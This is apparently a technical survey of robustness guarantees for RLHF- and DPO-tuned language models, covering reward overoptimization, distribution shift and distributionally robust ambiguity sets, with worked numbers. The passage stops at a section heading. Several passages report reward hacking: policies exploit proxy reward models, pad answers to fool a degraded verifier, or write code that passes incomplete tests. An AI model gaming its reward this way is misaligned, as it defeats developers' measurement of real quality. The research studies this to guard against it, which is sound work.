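# Robustness guarantees for fine-tuned policies: when they hold and when their assumptions fail

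## What a robustness guarantee for a fine-tuned policy says

A robustness guarantee for a fine-tuned policy is a theorem about a language model trained on a reward. It bounds how far the quality of the model's responses can fall when the prompts, the users' preferences or the responses differ from those in the training data. Developers can test a model on only a small sample of what people will ask it, so they want such theorems.

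The word "policy" comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. A language model's policy π assigns a probability π(y | x) to every possible response y to a prompt x. The true reward r(x, y) is a number for the quality the developer wants. J(π) measures how good the policy is by averaging r over prompts from some stated source and responses sampled from π. Nobody can compute J(π) for a real chat model, because nobody has r in a form that a computer can evaluate. Developers use a substitute for r, which causes most of the difficulty in this subject.

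### Where the reward comes from

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the standard recipe, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It starts from a model that developers have already fine-tuned on good example answers. This is the reference policy, π₀. It writes two responses to each of many prompts, and people mark the one they prefer. To get from these marks to a score, most methods assume the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons:

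P(a preferred to b | x) = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

The function σ is the logistic function. Two responses with equal reward each win half the time; a lead of 1 point wins 73% of the time and a lead of 3 points 95%. Only the difference enters, so adding the same amount to every response to a prompt changes nothing, and comparisons alone can never fix the absolute level of the reward. (A crowd of people with differing tastes need not fit any single r at all.)

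A neural network, often a copy of the reference policy with one extra layer that outputs a number, then learns scores r̂(x, y) that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. This is the reward model, and its score is the proxy reward. In the last step the developer trains the policy to maximize

the average of r̂(x, y), minus β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

The KL divergence KL(π ‖ π₀) is the average, over responses that π produces, of log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as the tuned policy favors responses that the reference policy seldom gives. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. The coefficient β sets the weight of the KL penalty. Rafailov and colleagues explain that the penalty is meant to keep the policy where the reward model is accurate and to stop it from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

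The exact solution to this objective is the policy that gives each response a probability proportional to π₀(y | x) · exp(r̂(x, y) / β). With β at 0.1, one extra point of proxy reward multiplies a response's odds by about 22,000. Direct preference optimization (DPO) rearranges this formula to express the reward as β log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula, so the developer can train the policy directly on the comparisons, as an ordinary classification problem. The reward is then implicit in the policy's probabilities, and no separate reward model is needed.

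For some tasks, a program can check the answer. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) for training that keeps the RLHF objective but replaces the reward model with a verification function, which gives a fixed reward for a correct answer and none otherwise. RLVR is usually applied to mathematics problems with known solutions and code with unit tests. According to *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), it often uses little or no KL penalty in practice. With a verifier, the developer doesn't have to guess at human preferences, but the verifier is still a proxy. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) gives the example of code that passes the available tests but fails on inputs the tests omit.

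### Overoptimization

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how much harm an imperfect proxy does. Human labels would have cost too much for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labelers and defined its score, the gold reward, as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses and trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimized against the proxies separately with reinforcement learning and with best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n responses and the experimenter keeps the one with the highest proxy reward.

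Both rewards rose at first, but beyond a certain distance from the initial policy the proxy reward kept rising while the gold reward fell, which is called overoptimization. Gao and colleagues fitted the gold reward with d(a − b·d) for best-of-n and d(a − b·log d) for reinforcement learning, where d is the square root of the KL divergence, and a and b depend on the size of the proxy and its data. The best-of-n curve is a parabola that peaks at d = a/2b and returns to its starting level at d = a/b. They chose its form using data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it predicted the results up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). Larger proxies and more comparisons raised the gold reward. Adding a KL penalty did not raise it and had the same effect as stopping the training early, though they warned that this result might depend on their training settings.

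Later experiments copy this design, and most find the same curve. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found the rise and fall in methods such as DPO, which have no separate reward model to exploit. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, found it when a language model judges responses against a rubric, or list of criteria. They graded an 8-billion-parameter policy every 20 training steps, once with the judge used in training and once with a stronger one. On medical prompts, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score rose to 72%. They point out that a constant bias in a judge would shift that judge's curve up or down, but could not make one curve fall while the other rises.

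Gold reward does not always fall. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, trained policies of 1 to 2 billion parameters with a standard KL penalty and scored them with the average of two gold models. Between 41% and 66% of the gain in proxy reward was not matched in gold reward, yet gold reward levelled off where earlier work suggested it would decline. They attribute this to the penalty, and gold reward did slip in an exploratory run with a weaker one. This fits the older finding about early stopping if the penalty halts the policy near the top of the curve. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) explains why no single curve shape can hold in every case. A proxy equal to the true reward plus a constant is wrong about every response but does no damage, because it ranks them all correctly. The damage depends on whether the errors line up with the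 behavior that optimization favors.

More data raises the peak gain in gold reward only slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They found that the peak gain grows roughly like the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If it followed that form exactly, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would increase the gain by about 40%. A plain logarithm fits almost as well for their smallest proxy, so the exact form is less certain than the fact that growth is slow. They tested best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled responses, and left policy training and human preferences for later work.

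The evidence is less settled for verifiable rewards. *Wrong the Same Way* describes one body of evidence in which training withstands a verifier's false positives and another in which training amplifies them. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) examines the mechanism more closely. It trains a 4-billion-parameter policy on deliberately degraded verifiers and also scores every response with an exact verifier, which shows the gap between the proxy and true rewards at each step. The policy learned to exploit one of the degraded verifiers by padding its answers.

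### Prompts, preferences and the policy's own responses

Three different things can move between training and use, and a theorem about one of them usually gives no protection against the others.

Prompt shift occurs when users send prompts that the people who compared responses never saw. Preference shift is a change in which responses people prefer, with the prompts and responses unchanged. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025) lists geography, demography, language and social trends among the causes of preference shift. A model tuned to one population's preferences can then give a second population the answer it likes less, even though nothing went wrong in training. Policy shift is a change in the responses. People compared responses from the reference policy, but the tuned policy produces different ones, which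 the reward model must also score.

Prompts and preferences shift because of events outside the training run, but fine-tuning causes policy shift by design, since a tuned policy that produced the same responses as the reference policy would have learned nothing. In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) call the reward model's error decision-dependent because optimization changes the responses and therefore where the reward model has to extrapolate.

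*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) illustrates this with an example that has three possible responses. The reference policy gives them probabilities of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02, and their true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The proxy mixes true acceptability with a spurious score, and it ranks the two common responses correctly but places the rare, bad one on top. Responses sampled from the reference policy have an average acceptability of 0.74. A policy that maximizes the proxy without restraint gives only the rare response, so the average drops to 0.4. A routine check would not reveal this problem if it compared pairs of different responses sampled from the reference policy. About 92% of those pairs consist of the two common responses, so the proxy would agree with the true ranking about 92% of the time. That figure is accurate for the reference policy,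 but the check needs to sample from the policy that maximizes the proxy.

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan et al., 2025) distinguishes overoptimization from ordinary overfitting. An overfitted model does badly on fresh data of the same kind as its training data. In overoptimization, the reward model can do well on fresh comparisons from the reference policy and still wrongly score the responses that the tuned policy has moved to, because those comparisons contain little or no evidence about them. Collecting new comparisons on the policy's current responses helps, but in many settings it is too expensive.

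### The parts of a guarantee

Most theorems in this field have the same basic structure. The version below simplifies one from Tang, Chen and He (2026), *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, by leaving out the terms about the KL penalty and keeping only the lower bound.

> Suppose all rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the policy π has a finite coverage constant C. Let e be the reward model's root-mean-square error on the prompts and responses it was trained on. After choosing π, draw n new prompts and one response from π to each, and let Ĵ be the average proxy reward of the n responses. With probability at least 1 − δ,
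>
> J(π) ≥ Ĵ − √(ln(1/δ) / 2n) − C·e.

The guarantee bounds J(π), the average true reward of one policy. Huang and colleagues instead bound J(π′) − J(π), the policy's shortfall against a comparison policy π′. This limits how much better π′ could be, but the two policies could both still be poor. Xu and colleagues bound the distance between the learned parameters and the best ones, which doesn't directly bound the quality of responses.

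The average in the guarantee is over prompts from one fixed source and responses from π itself. The theorem covers a change of prompts between labeling and evaluation only to the extent that C accounts for it, and it does not cover a change after evaluation. Tang and colleagues show that C is at most the product of a factor for prompt shift and a factor for policy shift, which helps with diagnosis because the two shifts call for different remedies. The formula does not account for preference shift. It assumes a single true reward r, which is no longer correct if users' preferences change.

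Some of the assumptions are easy to overlook. A finite C requires the reference policy to give some probability to everything the tuned policy might produce. The policy π must also be chosen before the n prompts are drawn, so a developer who tries many checkpoints on the same prompts and reports the best violates this assumption. Tang and colleagues have a second theorem for that case, in which the added penalty for M candidates fixed in advance grows only with the logarithm of M.

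The constant C measures coverage through density ratios, the probability of a response under the tuned policy divided by its probability under the reference policy, and it multiplies the reward model's error, e. This error is a distance from the true reward, and Tang and colleagues acknowledge that pairwise preference labels do not usually reveal it. Many papers also report only the rate at which a bound shrinks with more data and omit the constants, so readers cannot calculate the bound's value.

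The last term, the failure probability δ, covers only the chance that an unrepresentative sample of n prompts and responses makes the bound false. Setting δ = 0.05 does not mean there is a 95% chance that the policy is safe or that the assumptions hold. A team that runs twenty independent evaluations at this level should allow for one of the bounds being false.

### Informative, vacuous and misleading

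As a numerical example of the schematic theorem, suppose that n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, which makes the sampling term 0.012. Suppose also that e = 0.05, the reference policy has an average true reward of 0.60, and the tuned policy uses best-of-8 selection for each prompt. If there are no ties and no prompt shift, C is 8/√15, or about 2.1. With an average proxy reward of 0.85, the theorem gives J(π) ≥ 0.85 − 0.012 − 0.10, or about 0.73. Because this bound is above 0.60, a developer can rule out a reasonable worry, that tuning left the policy no better than before.

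If the number of candidates rises to 800 and the proxy reward to 0.95, the coverage constant is about 20, the last term is 1.00, and the theorem yields J(π) ≥ −0.06. This bound is vacuous, meaning that it is true but no tighter than what was already known, because every reward lies between 0 and 1. The policy may be excellent, but the theorem gives no reason to think so. To certify an improvement on 0.60 at this setting, the developer would need a reward model with about a third of the error. The setting is not extreme, since best-of-800 is less than 6 nats from the reference policy, within the range on which Gao and colleagues fitted their curve.

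Vacuous bounds are common for large models because many classical bounds grow with the number of parameters. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, avoided this by compressing what the model learned in fine-tuning into very few bits and counting only those bits in the bound. In four domains, including mathematics and programming, their guaranteed accuracy exceeds the base model's by 9–51% and comes within 6–11% of the tuned model's measured accuracy.

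A valid theorem can still mislead if someone reads it as covering more than it does or applies it where an assumption fails. In the example with a floor of 0.73, suppose that after release 30% of the prompts come from a field the evaluation left out, and the policy averages 0.2 on them and 0.74 on the rest. Users then get 0.58 on average, although the theorem is still true. The floor could also be wrong because the developer couldn't observe e and estimated it from the disagreement between the reward model and a second, larger one. If both models make the same errors and the real value of e is 0.15, the correct floor is 0.53, which is lower than the reference policy's score. Someone might also think the floor applies to each response, but the average can be 0.73 even if a quarter of the responses are worthless.

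Tight bounds require the same care. For programming, Zhu and colleagues bound the rate at which a verifier accepts the model's code on new prompts from the training distribution. This equals the rate of correct code only if the tests catch every error.

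## Ambiguity sets that reweight the data: KL, chi-squared and total variation

A developer may know that the mix of prompts or users will change after release, but not how. Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) prepares for this by training the model for the worst distribution in a set around the data, called the ambiguity set, whose size is called the radius. The most common sets contain every reweighting of the data within that radius. They take little computation because the worst reweighting has a simple formula, but reweighting can only raise or lower the weight of examples already in the data.

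### The robust objective

Let z be one training example. In DPO, z consists of a prompt, two responses and a label for the one that the annotator preferred. Its loss ℓ(z) is minus the logarithm of the probability that the policy's implicit reward gives to the recorded choice. Ordinary training minimizes the average loss under the data distribution P. DRO instead minimizes

the maximum, over all distributions Q with D(Q ‖ P) ≤ ρ, of the average of ℓ(z) under Q,

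where ρ is the radius. The f-divergences are a family of choices for D. Each one takes a convex function f with f(1) = 0 and averages it over the data:

D_f(Q ‖ P) = Σ P(z) · f(Q(z) / P(z)).

The ratio Q(z) / P(z) is the factor by which Q reweights example z. Setting f(t) = t log t gives the KL divergence, (t − 1)² gives chi-squared and ½|t − 1| gives total variation. Some papers halve chi-squared, so radii from different papers are not always comparable.

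### The KL dual

Maximizing over every distribution in the set sounds hard, but for KL it reduces to a search over a single number. Jin, Hu and Paschalidis (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF*, prove this with a Lagrange multiplier, and there is also a shorter route. Pick any τ > 0 and let Q_τ be the distribution proportional to P(z) · exp(ℓ(z) / τ). Expanding the definition of KL shows that, for every Q,

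average of ℓ under Q = τ log E[exp(ℓ/τ)] + τ KL(Q ‖ P) − τ KL(Q ‖ Q_τ),

where E is the average under P. The last KL term is never negative, and KL(Q ‖ P) is at most ρ inside the set. Therefore

worst-case loss ≤ τ log E[exp(ℓ/τ)] + τρ.

This bound holds for every τ, and its infimum over τ equals the worst-case loss. Normally, some τ puts Q_τ at distance exactly ρ from P. The inequality is then an equality, so the worst case is Q_τ, an exponential reweighting of the data. Here τ acts as a temperature. A low τ puts nearly all the weight on the examples with the highest loss, and a high τ leaves the weights almost equal. With n equally weighted examples, a radius of log n is large enough to include a distribution with all its weight on one example.

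The table shows the worst-case weights for four examples with losses 0.2, 0.4, 0.9 and 2.5. The KL set uses τ = 1, and the chi-squared and total variation sets are roughly the same size as the KL set.

| Loss | Ordinary training | KL, ρ = 0.46 | Chi-squared, ρ = 1 | Total variation, ρ = 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 25% | 7% | 3% | 0% |
| 0.4 | 25% | 9% | 8% | 5% |
| 0.9 | 25% | 14% | 22% | 25% |
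| 2.5 | 25% | 70% | 67% | 70% |
| Average loss | 1.00 | 1.93 | 1.90 | 2.00 |

The weights rise exponentially with the loss under KL and linearly under chi-squared. Jin and colleagues show that, as long as no weight would fall below zero, the worst-case loss under chi-squared is the mean plus √ρ times the standard deviation (here 0.90). Total variation moves weight from the lowest losses to the highest one.

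The loss of 2.5 on the fourth example means that the policy gives the recorded choice a probability of only 8%. The policy may have something to learn from this comparison, or the annotator may have clicked the wrong button. The formula gives the example 70% of the weight in either case. If the label is wrong, correcting it would reduce the loss to 0.09 and the weight to 17%. In DPO, the pull on an example's margin (the lead that the implicit reward gives to the recorded winner) is one minus the probability of the recorded choice. The mislabeled example supplies 45% of the total pull in ordinary DPO and 84% after the reweighting. A smaller radius reduces both the example's weight and the worst-case loss. At τ = 5, the radius is 0.018, the weight is 33% and the worst-case loss is only 1.18.

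Dong (2026), in *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, similarly warns that in contrastive learning, which trains a model to tell matching pairs from non-matching ones, an ambiguity set that is too large can emphasize outliers and mislabelled pairs. A developer worried mainly about labelling errors would want to put less weight on high losses instead. But the loss alone can't distinguish labelling errors from a minority of users whose preferences really do differ, so this would also discount the people a method against preference shift is meant to serve.

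### Which shifts fit inside the set

If Q gives any probability to something that has none under P, both KL and chi-squared are infinite, so no finite radius includes Q. Sets based on these divergences can cover changes in the proportions of what developers sampled, and the radius needed depends on how rare the part that grows was in the original data. The next table shows the smallest radius that covers a change in one group's share of the data when nothing changes within the groups.

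| Change in the group's share | KL | Chi-squared | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% to 20% | 0.14 | 0.47 | 0.15 |
| 5% to 50% | 0.83 | 4.3 | 0.45 |
| 0.1% to 50% | 2.8 | 249 | 0.50 |
| 0% to 10% | infinite | infinite | 0.10 |

These figures give the radius a practical meaning, but a radius of 0.83 allows every reweighting of that size, not just the one the developer had in mind. Some of the others put most of their weight on a few odd examples that no real population of users would produce.

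In practice the sets are narrower still. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) points out that replacing P with the training sample makes every Q in the set a distribution over that sample. If the sample has a few medical prompts, the worst-case Q may give them much more weight, but it can't include prompts in a language that the sample lacks.

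For preference shift, a KL set around the true distribution contains populations that reweighting the dataset can't reproduce. Under the Bradley–Terry model, either response could win any comparison, so the set includes populations with reversed preferences. A typical dataset, however, records only one label per pair. Reweighting can raise the share of comparisons in which an annotator dissented, but it can't add an opposite label that no annotator gave.

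These ambiguity sets mostly don't cover policy shift. A fixed dataset doesn't contain the tuned policy's new responses, and even a set centered on the true distribution would need a very large radius to cover them. For a single response, best-of-800 selection has a KL divergence of nearly 6 nats from the reference policy, while the radius in the worked example is 0.46.

### A fixed temperature: KLDPO

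Xu and colleagues turned the exponential formula into a training method, KLDPO. At each update, it computes the DPO loss ℓᵢ of each comparison i and weights that comparison in proportion to exp((ℓᵢ − ℓ̄) / τ), where ℓ̄ is the mean loss. Subtracting the mean has no effect once the weights are scaled to add up to 1. KLDPO then takes a gradient step on the weighted loss.

The developer sets τ, and the losses then determine the radius. If training shrinks all four losses in the worked example by a factor of ten, the radius at τ = 1 drops from 0.46 to 0.004. The theorem covers a fixed radius, which is a different procedure from the one the developer runs. Low values of τ also make the weighting very uneven. Xu and colleagues used values between 0.005 and 0.1, and at 0.005 a comparison whose loss is 0.05 higher than another's gets 22,000 times the weight. KLDPO raised an 8-billion-parameter model's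 score on IFEval, an instruction-following test, from 0.62 to as much as 0.75, but its score on a test of multistep reasoning fell from 0.44 to between 0.34 and 0.36.

Their bound applies to log-linear policies, in which the log-probability of a response is a linear function of fixed features, up to a normalizing term. Let θ̂ be the parameters learned from n comparisons and θ* the parameters that the same robust objective would select with unlimited data. With probability at least 1 − δ,

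‖θ̂ − θ*‖² ≤ √( 8 b² · exp(L/a) · log(2/δ) / (γ² λ² n) ).

L is the largest possible loss, and a and b are positive constants whose values the theorem does not give. The constant λ measures how well the data cover the features, and γ = β² e^{4βB} / (1 + e^{4βB})² is the smallest curvature of the loss when the parameter vector has length at most B.

Xu and colleagues note that the exponential factor is characteristic of KL sets. Each increase of 1 in L/a multiplies the number of comparisons needed to get the same bound by 2.7. The distance shrinks as n^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as much data, compared with 4 times for ordinary DPO.

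Suppose there are ten features, β = 0.1, B = 10, δ = 0.05, a = b = 1, and λ = 0.4, the largest value possible with ten features. With 10,000 comparisons, the theorem guarantees that θ̂ is within about 76 of θ*. This bound is vacuous, because any two parameter vectors of length at most 10 are within 20 of each other. It drops below 20 only after about 2 million comparisons.

### Total variation on paper and in a minibatch

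Unlike KL and chi-squared, total variation stays finite when Q puts probability outside the data. A set of radius ρ lets a fraction ρ of the probability move to any prompts, including ones nobody sampled. In theory this protects against new prompts, but the worst-case loss then includes ρ times the largest loss on any possible prompt, which nobody can measure.

Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, use total variation in all three places it could go: training the reward model, optimizing the policy against it, and DPO. Their algorithm draws a minibatch, a small random part of the data, finds the worst weights within ρ of equal weights on that batch, and takes a weighted gradient step. The calculation leaves out unsampled prompts, so it loses the extra protection.

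Batch calculations also mostly miss rare examples. Mandal and colleagues argue that the gap between the worst case in a batch of n and the worst case over all the data shrinks like √(log n / n). For total variation, this seems to need a further condition. Suppose one comparison in a million has a loss of 1, all others have a loss of 0, and ρ = 0.2. The worst-case loss over all the data is 0.2. A batch of 1,000 has about a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing the bad comparison, so its worst-case loss is about 0.0002 on average. For any batch size, a sufficiently rare comparison keeps the gap near 0.2. A chi-squared set has less of this problem because it limits how much weight a very rare example can receive.

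The theorem for the policy step assumes that every item in a batch keeps at least some fixed positive weight, and total variation violates this assumption. The worst-case reweighting removes weight from the best-scoring items first, so once ρ reaches 1/n, where n is the batch size, at least one item has no weight left (unless items tie). At ρ = 0.1, the smallest radius in the experiments, this happens in any batch of ten or more. The required batch size also grows with 1/ν², where ν is the probability of the rarest prompt. With 10,000 equally likely prompts, that factor alone is 100 million. The experiments also used proximal policy optimization (PPO), while the theorem is for natural policy gradient.

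The results use a 2-billion-parameter model and 400,000 comparisons from the Unified-Feedback dataset. Every score below is the percentage of pairs in which the trained model ranks the preferred response higher. The reward models are tested on RewardBench. For DPO, Unified-Feedback is the training distribution, and HHH Alignment and MT-Bench are the shifted test sets.

| Radius | Reward model, RewardBench | DPO, Unified-Feedback | DPO, HHH Alignment | DPO, MT-Bench |
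|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 72.3 | 60.9 | 69.2 | 61.1 |
| 0.1 | 72.7 | 61.3 | 68.9 | 61.9 |
| 0.2 | 72.9 | 61.7 | 69.0 | 62.5 |
| 0.4 | 61.0 | 62.2 | 68.5 | 64.4 |
| 0.8 | 54.1 | 64.4 | 70.6 | 63.5 |
| 1.0 | 46.4 | 64.5 | 64.5 | 62.5 |

The best robust reward model gains 0.6 points on average, about the size of the two scores' standard errors. It gains 4.6 points on reasoning but loses 2.5 on difficult chat. Larger radii make the reward model much worse, and at ρ = 1 it does worse than guessing. With PPO, a radius of 0.1 raises the MT-Bench score from 59.9 to 61.6, while larger radii score about the same as ordinary training.

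DPO gains more. At ρ = 1 the set contains every distribution over the batch, so the method trains only on the worst comparison in each batch. Accuracy still rises by 3.6 points on the training distribution, where a robust objective would normally give up some accuracy in exchange for protection elsewhere. Concentrating on hard comparisons may simply make a short training run more efficient, in which case these gains are weak evidence of robustness to shift.

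### Smaller and larger units than a comparison

The formulas can also reweight units other than whole comparisons. Jin and colleagues reweight parts of the policy's responses during reinforcement learning. They split each response into up to eight spans, cutting at tokens to which the policy gave a probability below 5%. They then average the PPO loss over each span and reweight the spans within the current batch. Their KL version fixes the radius and searches for the matching temperature at every step, so it computes the worst case that KLDPO only approximates. The theorem is exact for that batch, but it concerns only the computation and implies nothing about accuracy on new prompts.

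The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 10,000 mathematics problems, with a radius of 0.01 for KL and 0.1 for chi-squared. These sets are small, letting a quarter of the spans grow to about 31% of the weight under KL and 39% under chi-squared. On the competition problems of MATH-500, accuracy was 18.0% without reweighting, 22.4% with chi-squared and 18.8% with KL. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems close to the training data, reweighting raised accuracy from 73.2% to 78.7% and 77.3%. The gains were only 0.8 and 1.6 points when those problems were translated into Spanish. In programming, KL gained 2.7 points on one benchmark and lost 2.4 on another. Each figure comes from a single training run. The theory doesn't explain most of these results, because the largest gain is on the test closest to the training data and reweighting English spans can't produce Spanish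 ones.

An ambiguity set can also reweight whole groups instead of individual examples. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, worried that general divergence sets lead to training for implausible worst cases, so they let the set contain only mixtures of known groups. The worst mixture puts all its weight on the group with the highest average loss, so their method, group DRO, minimizes that group's loss. It needs a group label for every training example.

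Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, combine groups with two other kinds of shift and give each its own radius. Total variation limits how far the group proportions may move, a Wasserstein distance limits changes to the prompts within a group, and a third radius, ρ_S, caps the probability that any label flips. The cap on flips has a simple consequence. If m is the DPO margin, the worst-case loss is

log(1 + e^(−m)) + ρ_S · max(m, 0).

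In ordinary DPO, a larger margin always lowers the loss, but this loss is lowest at a margin of log((1 − ρ_S) / ρ_S), which is 2.9 when ρ_S is 5%. Training therefore doesn't push the policy to become extremely confident in any label. This doesn't help with the bad example in the four-loss calculation, because that example's margin is about −2.4 and the added term is zero for negative margins.

The finite-sample theorem for TPO also assumes log-linear policies, and its bound shrinks as the −1/4 power of the size of the smallest group. If that group has 500 of 100,000 comparisons, adding comparisons to the other groups does not improve the bound. Jian and Yang tested TPO on preferences they generated from an emotion dataset, with six groups found by a clustering algorithm. The table gives the worst-group accuracy of the smaller of their two models (0.5 billion parameters) after the group proportions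 changed.

| Method | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| DPO | 76.2% |
| Dr.DPO | 77.1% |
| TPO, groups only | 76.8% |
| TPO, prompts only | 80.4% |
| TPO, all three levels | 81.7% |

Reweighting the groups gained 0.6 points, even though the test changed the group proportions, while perturbing the prompts gained 4.3 points. On Jian and Yang's larger model, reweighting the groups made no difference (83.4% with and without it). Dr.DPO, an earlier robust version of DPO, targets errors in the recorded comparisons. On the larger model it scored below ordinary DPO under every shift, but it did well when Jian and Yang flipped a small share of the training labels with the largest margins.

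### When the network fits all its training data

Sagawa and colleagues had already found that reweighting made little difference in image and text classification. They chose three tasks in which a misleading cue predicts the right label for most of the training data. In Waterbirds, most waterbirds appear against water, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show one on land. The CelebA task is to identify hair color, which correlates with gender, and the MultiNLI task is to decide whether two sentences contradict each other, which correlates with words such as "never". They trained networks on each task using either ordinary training or group DRO. The table gives worst-group test accuracy, with ordinary training first and group DRO second.

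| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, until the network fits the data | 60.0%, 76.9% | 41.1%, 41.1% | 65.7%, 66.4% |
| Strong penalty on large weights | 21.3%, 84.6% | 37.8%, 86.7% | no improvement |
| Early stopping | 6.7%, 86.0% | 25.0%, 88.3% | 66.0%, 77.7% |

In the first row, both methods classify at least 99% of every training group correctly. When every training loss is close to zero, every weighted average of the losses is too, so training can barely reduce the robust objective any further. The failures in the rare group appear only on new data. Group DRO still helped on Waterbirds, but it barely helped on MultiNLI and did not help on CelebA.

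To fix this, Sagawa and colleagues kept the network from fitting the data perfectly, either by increasing the penalty on large weights from 0.0001 to 0.1 or 1.0 or by stopping training after a few passes. Ordinary training then did poorly on the rare group, but group DRO did not. Compared with the best ordinary result in each column, group DRO with early stopping raised worst-group accuracy by 12 to 47 points and lowered average accuracy by 1 to 4 points. Regularization without group DRO reduced worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and CelebA, so the improvement required both.

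Zhai and colleagues proved why the weights stop affecting the result in a linear model with more parameters than training examples, trained by gradient descent on squared error. Each step moves the parameters along a combination of the training inputs. The weights change the combination, but the parameters stay in the space those inputs span. If the inputs are linearly independent, only one point in that space fits all the examples, so every weighting that brings the training error to zero ends there. In a demonstration with six images of handwritten digits (five zeros and a one), ordinary training, fixed weights and group DRO all reached the same parameters.

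They extended the proof to very wide neural networks and to linear classifiers with logistic loss, where the parameters grow without limit but in the same direction for any weighting. They also showed that regularization must be strong enough to noticeably worsen the training fit before it can change a wide network's predictions much. If a wide network with a weight penalty still gets its squared training error below ε, its predictions differ from those of ordinary training by at most a constant times √ε.

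### A few epochs of preference tuning

For a log-linear policy, DPO is exactly a linear classifier trained with logistic loss on differences between features. The KLDPO bound of Xu and colleagues also assumes a log-linear policy, but it caps the size of the parameters and needs data that cover every feature, so the loss can't go to zero. The classification result of Zhai and colleagues assumes the opposite conditions, with at least as many parameters as examples, no cap, and training that continues indefinitely. A language model with billions of parameters and tens of thousands of comparisons looks more like the second case, except that training stops early.

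Preference tuning often stops very early. Jian and Yang trained for one epoch (one pass through the data) in their tests on general benchmarks, Mandal and colleagues trained their reward models for two, and Xu and colleagues chose two for their leaderboard comparison because ordinary DPO did best with two. Early stopping was one of the remedies that worked for Sagawa and colleagues, so reweighting may still be useful in preference tuning, though the older results imply that its effect should fade if training continues until the policy fits every label. KLDPO would then become ordinary DPO anyway, because at a fixed temperature its weights become equal as the losses approach zero. In reinforcement learning, the policy generates new responses for every batch, so there is no fixed set of responses to fit and the proofs don't apply directly.

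Short training doesn't guarantee a benefit either. Zhai and colleagues cite benchmark studies of real applications in which robust methods did not significantly outperform ordinary training, even with early stopping. For preference tuning, the most relevant data come from Xu and colleagues, who trained a 1-billion-parameter model with ordinary DPO for two, four and six epochs. Its IFEval score was 0.48 each time, while KLDPO reached 0.53 to 0.56 after two epochs, so training for fewer epochs doesn't explain KLDPO's advantage on that test. Because they ran KLDPO for only two epochs, the comparison doesn't show whether the advantage lasts once the policy fits its data. To find out, an experimenter would train with both methods well past that point, record the training loss, and measure accuracy on held-out comparisons from groups chosen in advance.

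## Ambiguity sets that move the data: Wasserstein distance

A Wasserstein ambiguity set lets probability move from a sampled example to a similar one, so it can include prompts that nobody sampled. Reweighting can only make sampled prompts more or less common. To use a Wasserstein set, the developer has to define a numerical distance between any two examples. Wang and colleagues build such a set around the reward, but most work on preference tuning builds it around the comparisons. The best-known method is Wasserstein DPO (WDPO), which Xu and colleagues developed alongside KLDPO. WDPO's main theorem guarantees nothing for a realistic model. Readers can check this because the theorem has an explicit formula for every constant except one measure of data coverage, which has a simple upper limit.

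### The cost of moving probability

Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning*, compare the idea to reshaping one pile of sand into another, where the work depends on how much sand moves and how far. A transport plan lists how much probability moves from each example z to each example z′. Given a distance d between examples, the Wasserstein distance of order p is

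W_p(P, Q) = the minimum, over all plans that turn P into Q, of (average of d(z, z′)^p)^(1/p).

Suppose a dataset contains only the prompt "How do I treat a burn?" After release, 10% of users ask "What helps with a scald?" instead. If the two sentences are 0.3 apart, the Wasserstein distance of order 1 between the old and new prompts is 10% of 0.3, or 0.03. Any ambiguity set with a radius of at least 0.03 contains the new mix, even though the second sentence isn't in the dataset.

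Unlike total variation, which is 0.10 whatever the new sentence is, the Wasserstein distance depends on how far the new sentence is from the original. If the same 10% of users asked for a limerick about taxes, at a distance of 2, the Wasserstein distance would be 0.20. A radius of 0.03 would allow only 1.5% of users to switch to limericks. Higher-order Wasserstein distances penalize long moves more heavily, so at order 2, the smallest radius that covers the scald question allows only 0.2% to switch.

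### Which sentences count as near

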